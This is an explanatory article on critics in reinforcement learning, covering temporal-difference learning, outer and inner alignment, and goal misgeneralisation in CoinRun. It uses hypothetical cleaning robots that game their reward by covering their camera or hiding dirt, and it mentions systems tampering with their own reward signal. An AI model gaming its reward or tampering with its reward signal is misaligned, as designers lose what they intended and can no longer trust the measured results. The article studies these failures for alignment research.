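# When a learned value function's errors serve or defeat its designers' intentions

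## Rewards, critics and what the designers want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error how to get a high score. At each step the system is in some situation, or state, and takes an action. The reward function, a rule chosen by the designers, then gives it a number called the reward. In chess the usual reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so nearly every move earns nothing.

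Training aims at the total. The return from a given moment is the sum of all the rewards that follow it, and most systems shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, the discount factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it determines how much distant rewards count relative to immediate ones.

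A return is only known afterwards, but a chess program has to pick its twelfth move long before the game is over, so many systems act on an estimate of the return. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the common arrangement, in which an actor selects the actions and a critic estimates how good they are. The actor's way of choosing is its policy. The critic is a learned value function, written $\hat V$. It takes a state, an action or a whole plan and outputs a single number, the return to expect from there if the actor keeps following its current policy.

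### How a critic learns

The standard way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate a little in the light of what happens one step later. Take a warehouse robot with γ at 0.9. At the loading bay its critic's estimate is 5. The robot drives into an aisle and receives a reward of 1 on the way, and for the aisle the critic's estimate is 6. One step of experience has produced a second opinion about the loading bay: the reward of 1, plus the discounted estimate for the aisle, 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which makes 6.4. The old estimate was 5, so the temporal-difference error is 1.4. Training then moves the old estimate part of the way, by a fraction α called the learning rate. With α at 0.1 the correction is 0.14 and the new estimate for the loading bay is 5.14. In symbols, for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$:

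$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,]$$

The actor learns from the same error of 1.4. A positive error means the step went better than the critic predicted, so training makes the robot more likely to drive into that aisle next time. A negative error would make it less likely.

Notice that the 6 was itself a guess. Training a critic partly on its own later estimates goes by the name of bootstrapping, and it can push a number the wrong way. Suppose the return that really awaits the robot in the aisle is 3. Then the correct figure for the loading bay is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, the old estimate of 5 was already too high, and the update has just raised it to 5.14. Nothing in the arithmetic gives this away. (The temporal-difference error, in other words, is not the critic's distance from the truth. It is only the distance between two of the critic's own estimates,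 with one real reward in between.)

More visits to the aisle usually correct the errors, because they lower the 6 and the loading bay's estimate then falls too. The estimates provably converge on the correct values if the critic is a table with one entry per state, the policy stays fixed, the system keeps visiting every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Most modern critics are neural networks, which use the same weights for every state, and the proof does not apply to them in general. A trainer can also avoid bootstrapping by waiting for the whole return and using it as the target. Such targets don't rely on another estimate, but they vary a great deal from one run to the next, so learning tends to be slow.

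This trade-off has divided the people who train language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains a critic alongside the model. Its rival, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. Instead, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), most reinforcement learning on language models now does without a critic, while a smaller body of work tries to repair it. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two algorithms over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of attempts. With larger batches, GRPO often beat the versions of PPO that bootstrapped heavily and matched those that bootstrapped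 lightly, but it needed still larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. Critics are therefore worth training when experience is scarce or tasks are long, but engineers still have to choose how far to trust their estimates.

### Why value is not reward

The reward function gives the reward at the current moment, while a critic estimates the total reward from that moment on. Even a perfect critic, therefore, would not be a copy of the reward function.

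Suppose a robot's reward at each step is its height above the ground in metres, and γ is again 0.9. At the top of a playground slide, 3 metres up and already slipping, the robot earns 3 now, 1 on the next step when it is most of the way down, and 0 from then on because it can't get back up. The value of being at the top is 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. Next to the slide is a platform 1 metre high where the robot can stand indefinitely. It earns 1 per step there, so the value of being on the platform is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The top of the slide therefore has three times the platform's reward but well under half its value.

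What a critic should match is the solution of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it. For a fixed policy it reads

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever is left to chance. The platform satisfies it, since 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. So does the top of the slide, since the point further down has a value of 1 and 3.9 = 3 + 0.9 × 1. A critic that copied the reward function would put the platform at 1, and the equation would fail, because the right-hand side comes to 1.9. A robot that followed such a critic would also climb the slide. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the version for the best possible policy, in which the system takes the best action available at each state:

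$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,V^*(s')\,] \right)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The temporal-difference update moves value estimates towards a solution of the fixed-policy equation one observed step at a time, without knowing the transition probabilities.

The reverse mistake, writing value into the reward function, can be worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in a world with three states. In the common state, the system gets a reward of 0 and typically waits a long time before leaving. It then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, and from there it can move to a goal with a large reward before returning to the common state. If the goal's reward is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full circuit gives a total reward of 99 in about 102 steps, or just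 under 1 per step.

Suppose somebody changes the stepping stone's reward from −1 to 5, reasoning that the stone is valuable because it leads to the goal. Standing on the stone for ever now scores 5 per step, while the full circuit scores about 1. A system that maximises the altered reward therefore stays on the stone and never reaches the goal. By the original reward it scores −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and his co-authors proved that in this world any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has the same effect once the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

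The same mistake can arise when a reward function is learned rather than written by hand. Developers often train reward functions on people's choices between pairs of outcomes, and people choose with the future in mind. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues also proved that if people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead, a common method of learning rewards recovers the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Their example has only three states, and there is still no general theorem, but they expect the mistake to cause trouble wherever states with large rewards are hard to return to and the unrewarding states that lead to them are easy to stay in.

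Some researchers deliberately replace the reward with a critic. *Unlocking the Critic* took a critic from an ordinary training run on mathematics, froze and calibrated it, then continued training the model with the critic's output as the only reward. Performance rose above that of the ordinary run, but the gain later disappeared.

### Three values for one plan

So far we have measured the critic's errors against the reward function. But the designers wrote or trained that function to get something they wanted, and it may not express that well. A plan therefore has three values: the critic's estimate, the value under the reward function, and the value by the designers' own standards. These can be compared as long as all three assume the same behaviour after the plan ends.

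The intended value, $V_I$, is the return the plan would earn under a reward function that fully matched the designers' intention. Nobody has written down such a function, but the designers' wishes and the effects the plan would have in the world still determine $V_I$.

The reward value, $V_R$, is the return that the plan would earn under the reward function in use. That function's code and, again, the facts together determine it. The designers can write the code without knowing $V_R$ for a plan that no one has tried. In language-model training, the "code" is often a second neural network that imitates human ratings. This reward model is also a trained estimate, but its output is the score, so it serves as the reward function and belongs with $V_R$ rather than with the critic.

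The learned value, $\hat V$, is the number the critic outputs. It is determined by which states the system visited during training, how the network generalizes from one state to another, and how far training has progressed.

The reward, the critic's estimates and the designers' aims can differ. Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot want a room without dirt, and they give the robot one point for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt. The robot works for an hour, with no discounting. Sweeping takes 20 minutes, so it earns 40 points. Pushing the dirt under the rug takes 5 minutes and earns 55 points, but the dirt is still in the room. The critic has been trained on many hours of sweeping and hardly any of pushing dirt under the rug.

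| Plan | Intended value $V_I$ | Reward value $V_R$ | Learned value $\hat V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Push the dirt under the rug | 0 | 55 | 20 |

A robot chooses the plan that its critic, a learned value function, rates highest. The critic's value for the rug is off by 35 points, and the robot sweeps the floor and gets the room clean.

### Outer and inner alignment

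AI safety researchers use the terms outer alignment and inner alignment to distinguish the two places where this chain can break. Steven Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (2026), part of a series on the safety of AI that would work somewhat like a human brain, defines both terms for systems with an actor and a critic. Outer alignment means that the reward function matches the designers' intention, so rewards are higher when the system does what the designers had in mind and lower when it does not. Inner alignment means that the critic matches the reward function, so the number the critic gives a plan reflects the reward that carrying out the plan would really bring. In the notation above, outer alignment concerns the step from $V_I$ to $V_R$ and inner alignment the step from $V_R$ to $\hat V$.

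Byrnes leaves open whose intention counts and what it ought to be. It might be one programmer's idea, a team's specification or a 700-page book of moral philosophy the team has decided to follow, and a system that faithfully served malicious designers would still count as aligned with them. He also warns that the division becomes less clear if the reward depends on what the system is thinking as well as what it does, for example if the score used a tool for reading the network's internal states. Almost every reward function in the research literature depends only on behaviour and its results, and the division works well enough for those.

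Both terms predate this use and come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, "inner" referred to an optimiser that arises inside a trained model when the network learns to run a search of its own. Inner alignment meant that the objective of this search agreed with the training objective.

An example that Evan Hubinger gave on the podcast AXRP fits both usages. A system trains on small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit, and then meets larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may navigate them skilfully but go to the arrow instead of the exit. In the 2019 sense, the fault would be that the network had formed an internal objective of getting to the arrow. In the actor-critic sense, it would be that the critic assigned a high value to arrows. The two senses differ in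 practice because engineers build the critic into an actor-critic system, while a hidden optimiser may never form.

By the actor-critic definitions, the cleaning robot fails on both counts, because its reward function gives reward for hidden dirt and its critic predicts that reward badly. Yet it sweeps the floor. A few successful tries with the rug would make the critic more accurate but the robot worse. Inaccuracy is not a safeguard in itself, however. If the same network had happened to assign a value of 70 to tipping out the rubbish bin, which earns no reward and is worth nothing to the designers, the robot would be doing that instead. The size of a critic's error therefore doesn't determine whether it does harm. That depends on whether the error moves the critic towards what the designers wanted or away from it.

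## Judging a critic's error against the designers' intention

A subtraction makes this comparison exact. The critic error is the learned value minus the reward value, and the reward gap is the reward value minus the intended value. Together they make up the critic's whole distance from the intention:

$$\hat V - V_I = (\hat V - V_R) + (V_R - V_I)$$

The equation holds for any plan and any numbers because $V_R$ cancels out. For the dirt under the rug, the critic error was 20 − 55 = −35 and the reward gap was 55 − 0 = +55, which add up to +20. The critic's estimate was therefore still 20 too high by the designers' standards, but a perfect critic's would have been 55 too high.

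Here the two parts had opposite signs and partly cancelled. If they have the same sign, they add up, and if one is zero, the total equals the other.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) already made this division, separating accidents caused by a wrong objective from accidents caused by poor learning of a right one. Between these it placed the case in which designers can judge the system's behaviour correctly but lack the resources to do so often. The subtraction also shows that a single plan can have both faults at once, and that each fault has a direction.

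### Two cleaning robots

Amodei and his co-authors wrote that an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it wouldn't find any. In a simple version of this example, the robot earns reward when its camera detects no dirt, and it can clean, cover the camera or do nothing.

| Option | $V_I$ | $V_R$ | $\hat V$ | Critic error | Reward gap | Total |
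|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 8 | 7 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cover the camera | −5 | 10 | 1 | −9 | +15 | +6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covering the camera has a negative intended value because the office stays dirty and the robot can no longer see where it is going. It has the highest reward value because a covered camera never detects dirt. The critic has little experience of covered cameras and estimates the option's value at 1, which is 9 below its reward value, so the robot cleans instead.

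Correcting the critic raises its estimate for covering the camera to 10 and its estimate for cleaning to 8, so the robot covers its camera. Every estimate now matches the reward function exactly, but the intended value of the robot's action has fallen from 8 to −5.

The damage appears suddenly as the critic improves. The robot keeps cleaning as long as the estimate for covering the camera is below 7, so the first five points of correction don't visibly change its behaviour. Somewhere past the sixth point, the robot switches to covering the camera.

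A second robot has a reward function that matches its designers' intention perfectly. It has always found dirt in the same corner, but today the dirt is in a new one. Going to the new corner is worth 8 and going to the usual corner is worth 0, by both the reward function and the designers' standards. The critic estimates these values as 1 and 7, so the robot drives to the usual corner and cleans a floor that is already clean.

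The reward gap is zero for both options, so the critic's error causes all the harm. Training on accurate returns would help, even if it corrected only one of the two estimates. The robot would go to the new corner if the usual corner's estimate fell to 0, below the new corner's 1, or if the new corner's estimate rose to 8, above the usual corner's 7. The two errors, −7 and +7, average to zero, so a designer who looked only at the average would find nothing wrong.

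The two faults can also cause harm together that neither would cause alone. Suppose the first robot can't reach its camera but can push furniture over some of the dirt. Pushing the furniture has an intended value of 1 and a reward value of 6, and the critic estimates it at 9. A perfect critic would rate cleaning higher, by 8 to 6, but this critic rates pushing the furniture higher, by 9 to 7. If the reward function were correct and the critic's error were still +3, the critic would rate pushing the furniture at 4 and the robot would clean.

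### Ranking and size

The largest critic error in these examples, −9, was the only one that helped. Its sign doesn't explain why, since the −7 error for the new corner was also negative and did harm. An error matters only when it changes which option ranks highest, so a critic that overrated every option by 100 points would lead to the same choices as a perfect one.

Numerical distance is a poor guide to ranking even between reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying every reward by a positive constant can move the numbers as far as one likes without changing the order in which the function ranks policies. Conversely, take a reward function with very small values and reverse all its signs. The two functions are close together numerically, and they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. (It follows that the reward gap only has a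 definite size once somebody has fixed the units of $V_I$. The tables here use the units of the reward.)

Size does put a limit on how much reward a system can lose. In 1994 Singh and Yee brought to machine learning a guarantee by Dimitri Bertsekas that a system which always takes its top-rated action will do reasonably well if its value function is close to the best achievable one, and they tightened it slightly. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give the usual form, in which the loss is at most

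$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the largest error at any state. With γ at 0.9 the multiplier is 18, and with γ at 0.99 it is 198. A critic that is never off by more than half a point could therefore cost up to 9 points in the first case and 99 in the second. The guarantee is real, but it is loose.

Farahmand (2011) uses the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, to explain why practitioners often see near-optimal behaviour from systems whose value estimates are still far from correct. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) gives a rule for when errors matter. If no estimate is off by more than a certain amount, the errors can change the chosen action only where the gap is at most twice that amount, because the best action's estimate can fall by at most that amount and its rival's can rise by at most the same. If two actions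 are worth 8 and 5, errors smaller than 1.5 can't change which one is ranked higher.

Rough estimates are therefore good enough when the gap between the actions' values is wide, and a wrong choice loses little when it is narrow. Farahmand proved that the loss is bounded by the largest error raised to a power of $1+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is zero or more and is larger when narrow gaps are rarer. If $\zeta$ is 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) supports the idea with experiments in which a change to the Bellman equation widened the gaps and improved performance significantly.

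*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) places the danger where the gap between actions' values is about as large as the noise in the estimates and neither is small. It also warns that errors can spread from state to state as the critic learns, and a clearly bad action can then look best because it leads to a region that the critic overrates.

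All these results measure the loss in reward, which limits what the designers can learn from them. The first robot would get a reward of 10 for covering the camera and 8 for cleaning, so the critic's mistake loses it 2 points. The same mistake gains 13 points when scored by the designers' intention. The reassuring part of the argument, that confusing two close options does little harm, fails when the options are close in reward but far apart by intention.

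Designers therefore need to compare the intended value of the option the system chooses with its critic as it is against that of the option it would choose if the critic were correct. If the first value is lower, the critic's error is harmful. The camera robot's error raises intended value by 13 points, while the corner robot's lowers it by 8 and the furniture robot's lowers it by 7.

Whether a critic's error serves the designers' intention depends on which options the system can reach. The error in the first robot's critic protects the office only while the robot can clean. Suppose its brush breaks. The critic values covering the camera at 1 and doing nothing at 0, so the robot covers the camera. A perfect critic would lead it to do the same, so the critic's error makes no difference here, and the reward gap causes the bad behavior.

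It also matters how bad the chosen option is. If a critic swaps the ranking of two nearly equal ways of sweeping, nobody would mind. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar point about reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not want. A system can fall short of the best possible result without hacking its reward, and the paper argues that a good definition needs a threshold of true value below which the result counts as hacking.

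A definition that relies on ranking alone is very demanding. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward function unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that if the system may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of reward functions meets this definition only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. In practice, nearly every reward function puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, so the designers have to ask which of those pairs the system will encounter and how much each error matters.

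### Three standards for an aligned critic

Researchers who discuss what it would take for a critic to count as aligned have proposed tests of quite different kinds.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, suggested a standard of reliability in a discussion with Byrnes. He proposed that a critic's predictions should be good on average and have at most a very low probability of being catastrophically bad. He sketched a more precise version, which he admitted was rough, in which the critic should be closer to the true value function than any altered version of that function that would lead to catastrophe is.

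The camera robot shows how this could work if covering the camera counts as the catastrophe, $V_I$ is the true value function, and distance is the largest difference on any option. The true values are 8 for cleaning and −5 for covering the camera. The smallest change that makes them equal moves each by 6.5, so a critic that is off by less than 6.5 on both still ranks cleaning higher. This is Kolomeytsev's rule again, since 6.5 is half the gap of 13. The robot's inaccurate critic is within this limit, with errors of 1 and 6, but the critic that is perfect by the reward function exceeds it, with an error of 15.

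But Demski's standard compares a critic with the objective used to train it, which here is the reward function. The perfect critic has a distance of zero from that objective, so it passes, and the robot still covers its camera. The standard guards against rare, terrible mistakes in predicting reward, but it protects the designers' wishes only as far as the reward function reflects them.

Byrnes replied with a standard that hardly involves accuracy. If the system is built to do nothing when its best option has a negative value, instead of taking the least bad one, it is enough that every catastrophic action gets a negative value. He imagined a component that compares each plan with murder, deception, things that would upset many people and things respectable people don't normally do, and that somehow never misses a catastrophe. The system must also not modify itself or build successors in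 ways that undermine the arrangement, and it must still be capable enough to do something useful, such as alignment research, rather than always doing nothing.

By this standard the corner robot passes, since going to the wrong corner is useless but not catastrophic. The camera robot fails if covering the camera counts as a catastrophe, because its critic scores that option +1. If the score had been −1, the robot would have stopped and waited when the brush broke. The critic could be wildly wrong about how much each harmless option is worth and still pass.

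The standard needs a meaningful zero, because adding 100 to every estimate would preserve the ranking but lift every catastrophe above the threshold. It also requires that doing nothing be safe, so Byrnes ruled out time-sensitive situations. Amodei and colleagues had already noted, in another context, that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all for a robot carrying a heavy box.

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes judges each training update instead of the finished critic. An update is good if it moves the critic's estimate closer to the designers' intention and bad if it moves it further away. He proposed this while discussing a system's plans to tamper with its own reward signal, which an accurate critic might rate very highly. The test gives the right answer for both robots. Raising the estimate for the new corner from 1 to 8 is good. Raising the estimate for the camera from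 1 to 10 is bad because it moves the estimate from 6 points above the intended value to 15 above it, even though the estimate now predicts reward perfectly.

A good update can still make behaviour worse. Suppose a critic values cleaning at 12 and covering the camera at 10. Both estimates are too high, and the robot cleans. An update then lowers cleaning to 9, much closer to its intended value of 8, so the robot covers the camera instead. The test is applied to one estimate at a time, but the robot's choice depends on how the estimates compare. This matters less over a full course of training, because a critic that kept approaching $V_I$ on every option would end up ranking them correctly.

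Byrnes's test is the most useful of the three for a faulty reward function, because it compares the critic with the intention directly. Demski's standard can also do this if we take $V_I$ as the true value function, and it accounts for rare disasters, which the update test does not. The threshold requires the least knowledge, only a reliable way of recognising catastrophes, but a critic could meet it and be useless for anything else. Applying any of the three requires some way of finding out what $V_I$ is.

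### What returns can measure

The critic's error is easier to measure than the designers' intention. Researchers run the system many times from a chosen situation, average the returns and compare the average with the critic's estimate. These returns are held out, meaning the critic did not train on them. This method works well for language models because an engineer can restart one from any point in a half-written answer.

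Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested critics this way on models learning to solve mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial solution is therefore the probability that the model will get the answer right from there. They estimated this probability by sampling 256 continuations at each step, which gives a typical sampling error of at most about 0.03.

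The critics looked well trained by the usual measure, accounting for 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of the estimates for the largest model were within 0.05 of the sampled value. The researchers then gave the critic five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it valued the best one highest. For most of training, its success rate was little better than the one in five expected by chance.

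A critic can estimate the chance of success well and still rank steps poorly, because most steps in a solution barely change that chance. It can do well overall by recognising which problems are hard and which solutions have already gone wrong, even if it cannot tell one next step from another. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with averages over nine sampled continuations, the models reached higher test accuracy and matched the ordinary method's best result in as little as a third of the time.

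Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether the critic's estimate rose and fell with the real chance of success. To estimate that chance, they sampled 128 continuations at each of nine points along a solution. In one case, the model went from a correct statement about $\sin^2 x$ to the false claim that $x = 0$ is the only solution. Its chance of success dropped by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Across all the solutions, the critic got the direction right 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last, so further training did not help.

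Some of those changes were tiny, and their direction could have been sampling noise. But in a separate test with a fixed model, the researchers kept only the changes larger than the noise, and standard critics still scored about 51 per cent. The researchers' own design, which makes each estimate by adding up contributions along the solution, scored about 54 per cent. It was only slightly better at getting the direction right, but models trained with it had average mathematics scores 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than models trained with the old critic.

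Held-out returns can thus reveal errors of ranking as well as errors of size, but they have two limits. The first is coverage. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues observe that testing a learned reward function on a set of examples shows only that the function is accurate on examples of that kind, and that optimising it takes the system to different ones. The same applies to critics. To measure the return for covering the camera, someone has to let a robot cover its camera, either in simulation or in the office. Some experiments are too dangerous to run outside simulation, such as letting a robot try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, an example from Amodei and colleagues.

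The other limit would remain even with unlimited testing, because designers calculate returns from the reward function itself. If the camera robot's designers measure the return for covering the camera, they get 10. The critic's estimate is 1, so they measure an error of −9. If the other robot's designers test the new corner, they get 8 against an estimate of 1, an error of −7. Both tests show the critic underestimating the return, so the designers can't tell from the numbers that they should distrust the reward function in the first case and the critic in the second.

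A person who looks at the two rooms can tell at once which is better, because one has a dirty floor and a covered camera and the other has a clean corner. Cases in which the critic and the reward disagree are therefore good ones for people to review, especially if they disagree about which option is best, since the designers' answer then determines whether correcting the critic would help. Often the person only needs to say whether a covered camera is better or worse than a clean floor, without giving either a score.

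Comparing the critic with the reward function to find where they differ will not reveal every fault. Once the camera robot's critic has learned the value of 10, it matches the reward function perfectly, so this comparison would miss the worst option in the table. Designers also have to check some of the plans on which the two match, starting with those rated highly.

Such checks take time, and people get them wrong. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. The robot could settle each case by asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object. *The technical alignment problem* adds that people can't always judge whether a system is doing the right thing, let alone whether it is doing it for the right reasons. This hardly matters for a dirty floor, but when nobody fully understands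 a plan, a real reward gap may be impossible to measure.

### When the intention is unclear

All of this assumes that the designers want something definite. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that their intention may be vague or even incoherent, and calls this a serious issue. If there is no fact about what they want, $V_I$ does not exist and the reward gap is undefined. The critic error is still defined, because it compares the critic only with the reward function.

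To judge whether a critic's error helps, the designers need to agree on the order of the options that the error would swap, but they don't need exact values. They may not know whether covering the camera should count as −5 or −50, but any figure below 8 makes cleaning the better option, so they can still judge that the critic's error helps.

Disagreement about how to rank the options is more serious. Suppose the robot can clear the papers off people's desks. One designer wants that and values it at 4, while another hates it and values it at −3. The reward function gives it 2, and the critic estimates −1. The only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0 on all four scales. The robot leaves the papers alone, but with a correct critic it would clear them. The critic's error harms the first designer and happens to benefit the second. There is no fact about whether it harms or benefits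 the team until they decide whose wishes count or how to combine them.

One person's preferences can also contradict each other. Somebody might prefer a quick clean to a thorough one because it is less disruptive, a thorough clean to an overnight one because the lights stay off at night, and an overnight clean to a quick one because the floor ends up cleaner. No scores for the three options can represent these preferences, because each option would have to score higher than itself. An AI system that tries to do what a person wants may discover such contradictions late. Byrnes describes one that starts with a simple model of its user as a single rational agent and later learns that the user has contradictory goals that change with the context. It is then no longer obvious what the original instruction, to do what the user wants, refers to.

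The objection therefore limits where the two-part split applies, but the split is still useful. When every reasonable reading of the designers' wishes ranks the relevant options the same way, as with a covered camera, the readings all agree on whether a critic's error is harmful. The split gives no answer when the readings conflict, which is most likely for plans unlike anything the designers have thought about. The critic also has the least experience with such plans.

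## How critics go wrong in unfamiliar situations

A critic learns about the situations that come up in training, and its estimate for any other situation is an extrapolation. Byrnes points out that a capable system has to rely on such extrapolations constantly, because much of intelligence consists of thinking of new plans, such as building a new invention or hacking its own reward signal. The critic has to estimate the value of each new plan by matching parts of it to older plans whose rewards are known.

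### What the training loss leaves open

Training adjusts the critic to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its estimates are from their targets. If the targets are full returns, the loss is typically the average squared error over the $N$ situations in the data:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat V(s_i) - G_i\right)^2$$

Here $G_i$ is the return that followed situation $s_i$. The intended value $V_I$ doesn't appear in the formula. The designers influence the result through the reward function, which determines the returns, and through their choice of training situations. Two critics that assign the same value to every training situation have the same loss, however much their values differ elsewhere.

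Suppose a coin worth 10 always lies next to a wall at the end of a game level, and the critic adds one contribution for seeing the coin and one for seeing the wall. Its estimates are perfect in training as long as the two contributions sum to 10. They could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or even 25 and −15. If somebody moves the coin away from the wall, only a critic that learned 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall still gives correct estimates.

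The choice among these pairs depends on inductive bias, meaning what the network learns most easily. Say the network's internal signal for the wall is three times as strong as its signal for the coin, perhaps because the wall fills more of the screen. The critic's estimate is then

$$\hat V = a\,c + 3\,b\,w$$

where $c$ and $w$ are 1 if the coin or the wall is in view and 0 if not, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights that training adjusts. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the estimate. Starting from zero, it therefore raises $b$ three times as fast as $a$, and it stops when $a + 3b = 10$, with $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 3. The coin now contributes 1 and the wall 9. A coin in the middle of the level gets an estimate of 1 instead of 10, and a bare wall gets 9 instead of 0. More training on the same levels won't help, because the loss is already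 zero.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. Some of these ambiguities remain however much ordinary data is collected. For example, Byrnes notes that a critic that values the reward signal itself, whatever triggers it, fits every possible reward history.

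### Wrong causes, missing concepts and changing concepts

Ambiguous data is one of several reasons that credit for a reward can go to the wrong thing. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the value of whatever the system treats as the cause of the reward, even if the real cause was something else. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches a man who mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, and from then on he is nervous around Jessa. Human superstitions form in much the same way.

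*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) gives an exact calculation of misplaced credit. The critic's input includes a quantity $v$ but omits another part of the state. Large values of $v$ tend to persist, and because the hidden part isn't available to account for this persistence, the critic learns to credit it to $v^2$. The correct coefficient for $v^2$ is 1.11, but the learned coefficient is 16.7, about fifteen times too large. The critic's formula could already express the true values exactly, so a bigger network would not have fixed the error. The error also makes the actor drift away from the best policy, even if it starts there. The drift disappears when the critic is given the whole state.

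Sometimes a critic goes wrong because the system lacks the right concept. Credit can only go to concepts that the system has, and early in training it has none, so the first ones to receive credit will be crude. For example, a kitchen robot's reward might depend on a laboratory test for bacteria. If the robot's model of the world contains shiny surfaces but no bacteria, the critic will learn to value shininess, and it will overrate a counter that someone has polished with a dirty cloth.

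Concepts can also change after the critic has learned to value them. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. A religious person who wants to get into heaven and then stops believing in heaven has a goal that no longer refers to anything. Byrnes imagines an AI system that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, until it reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything has a mind, including rocks. When it maps its old values onto this new picture, it no longer values human lives above rocks. Nobody has observed a crisis on this scale, and Byrnes stresses that nobody could know in advance when one would happen. The critic may have been accurate until that day, and the values it assigns change even if its weights don't, so simply halting its updates would not prevent the crisis.

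### The critic in CoinRun

The clearest experiment on what a critic has learned uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past hazards to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used training levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin gave the only reward, which was 10. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the hazards skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. The designers wanted the agents to collect the coin and the reward function rewarded exactly that, so the reward gap was zero and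 the failure came entirely from what the agents had learned.

To find out what the critic's value estimates depended on, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level, which worked well in training.

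They then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An agent that acted on the critic's estimates would have stayed at that spot, or come back to it after passing through the wall. Instead, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

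The critic had learned to value being next to the wall, a proxy for the coin, while the actor had learned a different proxy, moving right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". An engineer who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent would stop at the wall. The researchers also warn that an actor could learn the wrong goal this way even from a critic that had learned the true value function.

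The rules of the game help explain how the actor and critic could end up with different goals. Reaching the coin ended the level, so no training step took place beyond the wall, and training could not correct differences in how the two treated that area. The experiment covers one game and one network design. In that design, the actor and critic shared the layers that process the image, which was evidently not enough to give them the same goal.

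### Reading what a critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues also used attribution maps to look for the parts of the screen the critic responded to. These maps colour each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the researchers could not rule out from the maps that the coin also had some influence.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had developed a more elaborate version for an agent trained on the ordinary game for about 2 billion steps. They started from a hidden layer of the network that picks out objects. If $a_j$ are the activations in that layer and $F$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into a value, then

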